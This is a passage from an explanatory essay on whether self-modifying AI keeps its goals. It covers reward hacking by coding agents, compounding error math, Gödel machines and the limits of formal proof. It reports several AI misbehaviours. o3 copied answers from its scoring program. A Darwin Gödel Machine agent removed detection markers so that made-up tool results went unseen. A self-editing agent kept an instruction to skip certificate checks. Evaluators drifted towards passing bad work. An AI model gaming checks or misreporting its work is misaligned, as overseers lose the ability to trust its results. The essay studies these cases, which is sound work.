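Loosemore had a better case about checking. He quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky imagined an AI with the goal of maximising its programmers' satisfaction with its code, and noted that it might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. A goal of maximising approval encourages the AI to manufacture approval, but a rule that no plan may start until the programmers approve it would also apply to a plan to rewire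 their brains. Such a rule blocks the failure Yudkowsky described, though it needs a sound definition of approval and won't last if the AI has both a motive and the means to remove it.

Loosemore was also right that the danger depends on the design. If an AI's goals consist of millions of overlapping constraints learned from people, one badly worded sentence can't make it put people on dopamine drips. As it came to understand happiness better, its goals might improve along with its beliefs, and it would then have a reason to correct its goals. But someone still has to make the constraints favor what people want. People are swarm systems by Loosemore's definition, and some of them hurt others despite knowing exactly what their victims want.

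### Goals that come from training

Chatbots get their drives from training, not from a written list of supergoals that they score every outcome against. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the argument to such AIs. Today's AIs can't redesign themselves at will because they don't understand their own weights. An AI that could redesign itself would fix whatever it considered a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder, and an AI that doesn't care about people probably doesn't care about fixing that.

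The supplement adds that self-correction could remove good goals as well as preserve bad ones. If training happened to give an AI something like human curiosity, the AI might decide on reflection that calculating the usefulness of new information is more efficient, and replace its curiosity with that calculation. If developers had managed to instil a vaguely humane goal, the AI could discard it in the same way.

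Any mind that judges itself by its own standards will use them to decide what counts as a flaw, so this part of the argument applies to trained networks as much as to hand-written code. It is harder to say how far a trained AI's standards would differ from human ones. The supplement predicts that they would be very strange, because AIs by default have none of the motives that people share. But language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including many judgements of right and wrong, and their developers train them further on human preferences. That could bring their standards closer to ours than the supplement predicts, although a model can also learn what people would judge right or wrong without being motivated by those judgements.

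### Models that cheat on coding tasks

Coding agents offer some evidence about whether a model can know what people want and still do something else. When Claude replaced functions with empty stand-ins during the translation of Bun, it may simply have taken the request too literally. METR described clearer cases in June 2025. Researchers call them reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task.

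On one set of research-engineering tasks, METR found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast routine. Instead, it searched the running scoring program for the correct answer that program had already computed, and returned that. METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating like this fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

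A model's answer to a question doesn't prove that it had the same thought while working, but the correct answer here shows that the model could work out that the user would object. Training is a more plausible explanation for the cheating than ignorance. Developers often reward models for code that passes automatic tests, and a successful cheat earns that reward too. If this is the cause, the developers made a specification error, and training made the model good at meeting the wrong specification.

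The result also counts against Loosemore's hope that a different architecture would solve the problem. A network like o3 has no explicitly stated goal and is closer to his swarm than to his logical AI, yet it still did things it could recognise as unwanted. He could fairly answer that training a network to maximise one score brings back the single point of failure he wanted to avoid.

METR's figures also support a more hopeful view. On a larger set of general software tasks, it found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program there. Current models also usually infer what people leave unsaid. If someone asks a chatbot how to make an office happier, it will probably suggest shorter meetings, without needing a rule against dopamine drips. Hibbard and Loosemore had expected intelligent systems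 to understand people this way.

In the older debate, people assumed that the designers of a seed AI would have to specify its goals before it understood what people mean. A language model instead learns a great deal about human intentions from text before its developers train it to act on them. The developers can therefore use a concept that the model already has, although they still have to select for it by rewarding some answers and not others.

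Developers can apparently reduce cheating in this way. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invite them. But training discourages only the cheating that a grader detects. If a coding agent speeds up its checker by skipping tests, and the grader measures only speed and the final verdict, training rewards the agent for skipping them. A more skilful agent may hide the skipped tests better, and it has no reason to restore them unless it also cares what the checker was for.

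## How small errors add up over repeated self-modification

An AI with sound goals and a very low error rate can still go wrong if it edits itself often enough. Suppose edit number i has a chance pᵢ of introducing a fault that nobody can undo afterwards, such as a change to the goal system that the AI then defends. If the edits are independent, the chance of getting through n edits without such a fault is

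S(n) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When the risks are small, this is close to e raised to the power −(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), so the chance of survival depends on their sum. Over an endless series of edits, that chance stays above zero only if the sum is finite.

The table compares four ways the risk might behave.

| Risk per edit | Survival after 1,000 edits | After a million | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
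| Always 0.1% | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and halves each time | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the edit number | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a thousandth of itself each time | 0.2% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Even a constant 0.1% risk per edit adds up quickly, because an AI with a 30-second checker could make 1,000 edits in about eight hours. In the second row, the risks add up to only 2%, however long the AI continues. In the third row, the sum grows without limit, so the chance of survival tends to zero, but it would take about 10³⁰ edits to fall to 50%. In the fourth row, the sum is finite, but the AI still has almost no chance of surviving because the risks total about 10 before they fade.

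The 2001 argument therefore works only if the risk from each edit falls fast enough to keep the total risk small. How fast it falls depends on how quickly the edits improve the AI's ability to edit itself. Suppose the risk is inversely proportional to this ability and starts at 0.1%. If each edit raises ability by 1%, the risks add up to about 10%, and the AI has a 90% chance of never ruining itself. If each edit instead adds a fixed amount of ability, the risk eventually falls only as fast as in the third row.

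Improvement may also stop. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to reach the limits of its hardware, and once its ability levels off, the risk per edit probably will too. If the risk settles at one in a million, another million edits cut the chance of survival to 37% of what it was. The AI could avoid this by no longer editing itself, and it would give up little if few improvements remained.

### Connected errors and recovery

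The formula still works when edits are not independent, provided that pᵢ is the chance of an unrecoverable fault at edit i given that no earlier edit caused one. Dependence between edits can raise or lower these chances.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI's design has a flaw that gives every edit a 1% risk, and that its edits otherwise carry no risk. The first edit then has an average risk of 0.1%, as in the first row of the table. But the AI has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 edits rather than 37%, because only the flawed design is dangerous. A long run of good edits is also evidence that the design is sound.

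The risk per edit can also rise, which is more worrying for an AI that edits its own checker. The replacement checker that reused old test results did no damage when the AI installed it. But if it raised the risk of each later edit from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 edits would drop from 90% to 0.004%.

If somebody catches and reverses 99 of every 100 serious faults, a fault rate of 0.1% per edit becomes an unrecoverable rate of 0.001%. The AI then has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 edits, and its chance falls to 37% only after 100,000. Recovery allows a hundred times as many edits for the same risk, but the chance of an unrecoverable fault still approaches 100% as edits accumulate unless recovery keeps improving. Recovery also requires somebody who wants to restore the old version, and an AI whose goals have changed no longer wants that.

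Edits can damage an AI gradually even when no single edit looks like a fault. If 1,000 edits each shift an AI's goals by the same small amount in random directions, the shifts partly cancel, and the goals typically end up about 32 times that amount from where they began. If all the edits push the same way, the distance is 1,000 times that amount. A checker that compares each version only with the one before can miss this. If it allows a 0.1% loss of performance per edit, an AI could lose 63% of its performance over 1,000 edits. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this problem bio-creep. Comparing every version with the original would prevent it, but would also block changes that people wanted.

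### Drift followed by lock-in

Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of positions written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, describes how an AI's values might stop drifting without anyone correcting the drift. In what he considered the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that begins to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes are improvements on balance, but they may also shift its values. Later it becomes intelligent enough to improve itself with guarantees, and its values never change again.

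In the formula, the risk per edit falls to zero after a limited number of edits, so the probability that the original values survive stays at the level it reached by the end of the haphazard period. If the AI made 1,000 haphazard edits, each with a 0.1% risk of corrupting its values, it has a 37% chance of still having its original values, and it will keep them. In the other 63% of cases, it will keep the wrong values just as reliably, because it stops making mistakes, as the 2001 argument predicted, and this makes the earlier ones permanent.

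Yudkowsky wanted an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values, even at the start. He hoped for techniques that could guarantee this through "a billion sequential self-modifications". If every edit carried the same risk of altering the AI's values, that risk could be no more than one in 100 billion for the AI to have a 99% chance of keeping its values through a billion edits. No practical amount of testing could confirm a rate that low, so he looked to proof. He wanted the guarantee to cover the criterion the AI uses to choose actions, not the effects of those actions on the outside world.

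Yudkowsky deliberately listed these positions without defending them. The default case assumes that nobody corrects the AI during the haphazard period, which is more plausible if that period is short. He thought the main increase in capability could take a week, but that his argument would still hold if it took two years. A commenter replied that if the AI were noticed after the first year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The outcome also depends on how far the AI's values drift, since a small shift in its priorities need not be a disaster.

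### When self-modification is harmless

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent that is free to rewrite itself would do so harmfully. At each step of their model, the agent acts on the world and also chooses its policy for the next step, meaning the rule that will select its next action. A utility function gives each step a score u between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

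u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

Everitt and colleagues compared three agents, which differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Which goals it uses to judge the future | Whose choices it expects in the future | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present policy's | Gives itself goals that are always satisfied |
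| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy's | Doesn't care which policy it installs |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Those of the policy it installs | Makes only harmless changes |

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent enters the command because its future self will always get a utility of 1. The realistic agent doesn't, because a future self that got the same utility from every move would be worse at winning.

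Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent begins with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi, but it adds the important condition that the agent must foresee how a new policy will change its actions. An ignorant agent also has good goals, but it doesn't foresee this change, so it may install a disastrous policy by accident.

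The realistic agent never makes an accidental edit because the model assumes that it optimises perfectly and knows exactly which policy each action will install. The proof also covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy could behave badly in situations that should never arise. The agent could still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. If the designers chose the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to replace it.

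### Agents that choose slightly badly

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but dropped the assumption of perfect rationality. They first considered an ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices cost it at most ε of expected future utility compared with the best possible choices. An agent like this that can rewrite itself may become much worse over time. By step t, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

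ε / γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ)

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at step 1, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε today can accept a much larger loss if it comes later. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the most the agent can expect is 100, and ε is 0.1. The possible loss is 0.1% of the maximum at first, 1% after about 230 steps, 10% after about 460 and 100% after about 690. The agent might therefore install a successor that works well for 690 steps and achieves nothing afterwards, because it calculates today that the mistake is negligible.

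Tětek and colleagues found no such deterioration in agents that optimise perfectly but have slight errors in their utility function, their beliefs about the environment or their discount factor. Such an agent has no reason to install a successor that does worse by its own standards, so rewriting itself doesn't increase the loss.

Prediction errors can still cause a large loss even if they never grow. If the predictions of the agent in the example are off by at most one percentage point at each step, the upper bound on its loss is 99.5 of its 100 units, and Tětek and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss is at least half that bound. By comparison, if its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose up to 2 units.

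In this model, the only mistake that compounds is choosing a worse policy than the agent could have, given what it knows. This is closest to an implementation error. But the model assumes that the agent's beliefs about the environment don't depend on how it modifies itself, and that the agent knows what policy it is installing. The model therefore leaves out errors in predicting how an edit will change the agent.

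Tětek and colleagues calculated worst cases and did not claim that real agents would do this badly. They assumed unlimited self-modification and no human correction. The theorem also assumes a limit only on the error of the agent's first choice. If every successor stayed within ε of the best possible policy in every situation, the loss would never exceed ε. Exponential decline is possible because an agent that makes small errors can install a successor that makes larger ones.

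### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have now run small experiments of this kind with real software. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system begins with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code around it. The agent reads records of its own failed tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The model's weights stay the same.

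The new agent then attempts a set of coding tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it goes into an archive. The system picks the next agent to modify from anywhere in the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had given itself better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing among them. When Zhang and colleagues substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying model, the original code solved 19% of tasks and the improved code solved 59.5%.

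On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some shrinkage is normal when people choose the best of many candidates by a noisy test, because the winner's score usually reflects luck as well as ability. An AI that judges its edits this way will overestimate its progress.

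The archive provides a way to recover from bad edits that is external to the agent. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without it, which always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, and a bad edit in that version made later improvements harder. With the archive, a bad edit affects only one branch. If a single chain of edits has a 37% chance of survival, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten independent chains will survive. But this helps only if the test distinguishes good branches from bad ones.

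In another run, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a problem with its language model, which sometimes made up the results of tools, for example by writing that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 with a function that relied on special markers in the agent's records. After only two modifications, one agent reached a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the function could no longer detect made-up results. An agent that reduced the problem without gaming the function scored 1.67. The agents couldn't see the scoring function in this run, and gaming was more common when they could.

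Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour in any of the agents. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not change the archive or the rules for choosing the next parent. The experiment shows that a language model can make useful edits to the code around it and can defeat a checker it can't see, but it doesn't test what happens when the agent can also rewrite the selection process.

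### Drift over repeated updates

Other experiments have gone further and let an agent revise its own method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) surveys this work. In one system, Hyperagents, one agent performs tasks and a second edits both the first and itself. Roesner and Kohno gave the system test tasks involving websites whose security certificates no recognised authority had signed. The second agent added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

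The experimenters planted those tasks deliberately, so the result shows how such a fault can last, but not how often one arises by chance. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to remove code it had no use for, but an instruction to skip a security check usually doesn't lower the score, so selection by score doesn't favor removing it.

The system that checks an AI's work can also drift. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI's skills and its evaluator developed together. Without fixed reference points for the evaluator, one of its measures eventually passed almost every report. In another study, a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In this position, an AI's measured error rate would fall towards zero, as predicted in the 2001 argument, while its real error rate rose.

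Safety can also decline when nobody plants a fault. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when that data contained nothing openly harmful. When agents changed by accumulating memories of past tasks, a countermeasure improved their safety but didn't fully restore it. *SEABench* (2026) criticises such work for comparing agents before and after a series of changes without establishing that the changes caused the failures. Its benchmark is meant to trace failures to particular changes, and Pu and colleagues report finding safety failures alongside better task performance.

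*SAHOO* (2026) introduces a Goal Drift Index to measure drift over repeated cycles of improvement. The index combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution. In tests on three types of task, quality improved while the system stayed within its limits on drift. However, a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean a change in goals, and it is not yet known how well the index would work against a system trying to evade it.

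All these chains are short compared with the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. The survey's main examples of systems that rewrite their own code or methods include one with 15 self-edits and one with 100 rounds of search. Even 100 edits in a row without a serious fault would show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk per edit was below about 3%. At 3%, an AI would have almost no chance of making 1,000 edits without a serious fault. The experiments can reveal ways for errors to persist, but they are too short to show that the risk falls fast enough.

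### Limiting the total risk

Designers don't have to wait for the risk to fall by itself. They can demand stronger evidence for each new edit, so that the chances of accepting a bad one have a finite sum. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the designers first choose a limit on the probability of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the system, say 5%. The first test may use up 2.5 percentage points of this, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42. In general, test number k gets

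5% / (k × (k + 1))

and these shares add up to exactly 5%, even over an endless series. The limit holds whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

Wu and colleagues tried this on programs that calculate the areas under curves, where they could work out exactly whether each change was an improvement. They first ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds in which a program adopted any change that did better on eight sample problems. In 76.5% of the series, it adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. A constant chance of about 3.6% per round of adopting such a change would produce the same figure. Many of these changes may have been harmless, because the count includes changes that made no difference.

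Stricter tests need more examples, but the number rises slowly. Suppose a change improves the success rate by two percentage points, and the designers want an 80% chance of accepting it. Under Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 51,000 examples are enough for the first edit, 144,000 for the thousandth and 231,000 for the millionth. The size of the improvement matters much more, because halving it quadruples the number of examples needed. As a system gets better, its remaining improvements will probably get smaller.

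Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, considered such a limit too strict for ordinary use because it also blocks many good changes. They instead limited the expected proportion of bad changes among those accepted. In their experiments, language-model agents modified their own prompts, tools and procedures for answering questions and writing code. When an agent accepted every change that raised its score on a validation set, 45.59% of the accepted changes made it worse. With their method, the figure was 2.78%, and the agents ended up performing better than with stricter statistical rules.

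Limiting the proportion of bad changes works for faults that an AI can survive. If 2.78% of accepted changes are bad, 1,000 of them will include about 28 bad ones, and a single unrecoverable fault among those would ruin the AI. The method also lets designers tolerate a small loss from each change, so performance could still gradually decline.

Both methods measure improvement by a score that people choose, so neither would detect a change that raised the score but damaged something the score doesn't measure. The guarantee of Wu and colleagues also holds only if the AI doesn't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of used-up risk. To replace its one-hour checker with a 30-second one, the AI would need a separate argument that the new checker was sound.

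## Proving a change correct before making it

An AI that wants to replace its checker could first try to prove that the new one meets its specification. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, so it might provide reliability over a billion edits that testing can't confirm. In 2001, Yudkowsky doubted that proof had much to do with intelligence. By 2004, he thought that a self-improving AI without something close to proof would probably kill everyone.

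### Yudkowsky's change of mind

*Creating Friendly AI* quotes Yudkowsky's own Law of Pragmatism, which holds that any form of thinking that people can formalise mathematically, or implement in a provably correct way, is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". Yudkowsky used it to explain why a working goal system couldn't simply apply the formula for scoring actions. A mind with limited computing power has to revise its plans as it learns more and rely on rules of thumb that usually work but can't be proven correct, because they sometimes fail.

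Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He also listed ways researchers could wipe out humanity by mistake. One was to build an AI that modifies itself by a probabilistic method, such as directed evolution, and doesn't keep a fixed target. Another was to build an AI that uses deduction to keep its target with a probability of about 100%, when its programmers have misunderstood that target. So he now considered near-certain deduction necessary, but not enough. He thought keeping a target fixed was "relatively straightforward" in theory compared with choosing a safe one, though the limits on self-trust that follow from Löb's theorem make this look optimistic.

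In a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky explained what had changed his mind. In late 2002, he concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal if it had worked. He had prepared careful arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge, but good arguments for taking a risk don't make it smaller. He decided that the only safe policy would have been "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He also stopped accepting competition as an excuse, because the problem doesn't become easier when rivals are careless.

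The essay's standard is positive knowledge of safety, not formal proof. An engineer can have good reasons to trust a bridge without a formal proof that it will stand. One commenter went further, concluding that any robust solution would have to be programmed from proofs. He wrote that if an arithmetic overflow could raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, the designers would need very strong assurance that no overflow could happen.

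The Law of Pragmatism and the later demand for proof conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply to different things. An AI may be unable to prove that a new rule of thumb leads to good plans, but it could still prove that the new code applies the rule as written and never changes the part of memory that holds the goals. The AI could then use unproven rules of thumb in its thinking while keeping strict control over its edits.

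### The chip analogy

In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky considered an AI that wants to keep its goals but makes a mistake while modifying itself. As a model of reliable change, he pointed to engineers designing a chip with 155 million transistors. They can't patch the chip after selling it, so they use formal proof to check the design.

Chip makers had a strong reason to prove their designs correct. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table in the chip lacked five entries. The error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. Replacing the chips cost Intel 475 million dollars.

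In the method Yudkowsky described, a person chooses the next intermediate claim, a complex program searches for a formal proof of it, and a simple verifier checks every step. The person guides the search because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The verifier is necessary because people make mistakes, and mathematicians occasionally find a flaw in a proof they had accepted.

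A careful reader who misjudges one step in a million will almost certainly check a ten-step proof correctly, but will make about 10,000 mistakes in a proof of ten billion steps. A computer verifier applies the same few rules to each step, so if the rules are right and the hardware works, it checks long proofs as reliably as short ones. Yudkowsky therefore considered a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps as reliable as one of ten. He suggested that an AI might invent large designs as people do but check them as strictly as a machine does, and so keep its goals through many self-modifications. He didn't work out the idea in detail, and used it mainly to argue that nobody should call the problem impossible without studying it.

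Proof also suits repeated self-modification because it can avoid a significant independent risk of catastrophe at each edit. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives this, rather than absolute safety, as the purpose of proof. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms describing an AI's hardware contain a serious error, and that its proofs are otherwise sound. All its edits rely on the same axioms, so the chance of disaster is at most 1% whether it makes one edit or a billion. If each edit instead carried its own 1% risk, the AI would almost certainly not survive 1,000 of them.

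Chips are a favourable case for proof, however, because a part such as a multiplier has an uncontroversial specification that takes only a line or two. An AI's goal system has no equally short and uncontroversial specification. Even for chips, companies have generally reserved full proofs for selected parts, such as the arithmetic units, and tested the rest.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

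*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a detailed design for an AI that makes only proven changes before Yudkowsky wrote about chips. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world from the beginning, though probably not very well. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

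It reasons from axioms that the designers supply. These describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what is known about the environment, what each action costs and which inputs count as rewards. They also include the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, the text of the initial program, and the utility function the machine has to maximise. A program can contain its own description without going round in circles, since it is possible to write a program that prints its own text. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility at time t is the expected value of all the rewards from then until the end of the machine's life at time T:

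u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

The searcher tries many short programs that each generate a proof, instead of writing out every possible proof in order of length. It gives more time to programs with a higher initial probability. These programs can lengthen a proof only in permitted ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the machine's own memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof. Each can also write a candidate for the new code, which Schmidhuber calls the switchprog.

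The search stops when a proof ends in what he calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

The machine then checks whether there is still time to act before t₁, since finding and checking the proof may have taken too long. If there is, it sets a bit in memory from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to the new code, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

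Some target theorems could be easy to prove, because the machine only has to show which option is better, not how good either is. Schmidhuber's example is a change that makes part of the proof searcher run twice as fast. If the new part gives the same results and takes a moment to install, the change is worth making for almost any goal. The 30-second checker would be similar if the AI could prove that it always gave the same result as the old one.

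### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that every switch a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that switching has higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search, which includes the value of anything the searcher might find later. Suppose the present code would earn 100 units of utility if the machine stopped searching, and a candidate would earn 103. The machine switches only if continuing to search has an expected utility below 103. If that figure is 107, even after subtracting the utility lost to searching, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps looking.

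The proof of this result is short, because the target theorem already contains the comparison with waiting. Proving a target theorem is harder, because it requires reasoning about everything the machine's own searcher might do later. Schmidhuber also gave a relaxed version that lets the machine switch as soon as it can prove that the change won't make things worse.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber acknowledged that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine would never prove a target theorem, and so would run its initial problem solver forever. He didn't think this should worry anyone, because people couldn't do much with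 an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt unproven improvements, and most of the useful edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine were unproven.

A real machine could also run out of time. The searcher's running time grows at the optimal rate as problems get harder, but that rate ignores a constant factor of 1/P, where P is the probability the searcher initially assigned to the program that generates the proof. If that program consists of 50 instructions, each chosen from 16 possibilities, the factor is 16⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 10⁴² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Schmidhuber expected early rewrites to speed up the search, but the machine has to find those rewrites first.

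The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, because a machine with contradictory axioms could prove any target theorem. But consistent axioms can still describe a computer or a world that doesn't exist, in which case the machine would optimise for that world. The designers can also choose any utility function they can write down, so a Gödel machine with badly chosen goals would become better at pursuing those goals.

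### Faults that a proof leaves out

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) write in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a proof about an AI has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The AI can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ isn't what people wanted. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, and a proof that it collects the maximum amount of dirt would still be correct.

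Binary search shows how φ can fail in a very small program. It finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating on the remaining half. In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley gave a version with a proof that it was correct. Joshua Bloch based the version in Java's standard library on Bentley's. In *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006), Bloch reported that the Java version had contained a bug for about nine years.

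The program found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by two. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If the lowest position is 1.2 billion and the highest is 1.3 billion, their sum is too large and wraps round to −1,794,967,296. The program then looks for an item at position −897,483,648 and crashes. The proof was about whole numbers of unlimited size, but the program used 32-bit numbers. Nobody noticed for years because few people searched lists of more than a billion items.

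A better model of the hardware would have exposed the bug. In Schmidhuber's sample axiom, for instance, a 64-bit counter goes up by one only if it hasn't reached its maximum. A machine-checked proof that used such an axiom would have failed at the addition. But somebody has to think to include each relevant fact about the machine, and some, such as the possibility of a rare electrical fault, are hard to express.

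In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for faults of this kind in three larger programs. Each program keeps data consistent across several computers and has machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Eleven were in the unproven code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. One of these could lose a server's saved data if the server crashed while replacing it. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

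They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gave a similar result. They fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a few errors in its unverified parts. After its developer fixed those, they found no more wrong translations in about six years of computing time. Proof works very well on what it covers, but errors can remain in the unverified parts around it.

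For a self-modifying AI, proving a change correct before making it would be a great improvement over testing. But the limits of proof also matter more for such an AI than for other software. A bug in the verifier puts every proof it accepts in doubt. Designers can reduce this risk by using a verifier small enough for people to read, or several verifiers written by different people. They can't do much about an edit that changes how the AI interacts with something outside the formal model used in the proof.

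### The price of a proof

The seL4 microkernel, the central part of an operating system, is the best-known example of how much work a complete proof takes. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each line of code. The verification work took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into the proof itself and the rest into general tools that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 2.2 person-years.

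The work exposed 144 bugs in the C code, on top of 16 that testing and use had already revealed. The result still depended on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the system. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof for the 780,000 lines of Rust in the new version of Bun would take nearly 1,000 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because large programs have more parts that affect one another.

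A self-modifying AI would also have to keep its proofs up to date. Klein and colleagues found that local changes took little work to verify again, but one new feature took about a person-year because it interacted with so much of the kernel, even though it affected less than 5% of the code. An AI that redesigned how its parts work together would mostly be making changes that, like this feature, take a lot of work to verify again.

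### Doubts that proof could come in time

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once worked with the Singularity Institute, doubted that Yudkowsky's approach was practical. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he was sceptical that theory alone would produce large breakthroughs, although he was glad that people were working on theory as well as code. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he objected that a proof of safety would be about a mathematical computer, while real computers are physical objects, and people's understanding of physics has changed radically several times. He expected researchers to learn more about the ethics of advanced AI by building and studying early systems.

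In the same comment thread, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected to the order of work. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and that the first powerful AI would arrive before the solution. Because a provably safe design would be no use if somebody else's AI had already killed everyone, he wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if nobody could prove much about it. Yudkowsky answered that competition doesn't lower the standard a design has to meet.

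*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* illustrates this disagreement with hypothetical numbers. It favors a 40% chance of having a measure that provides 40% safety over a 10% chance of complete safety. On those figures, the partial measure succeeds 16% of the time and the proof 10%.

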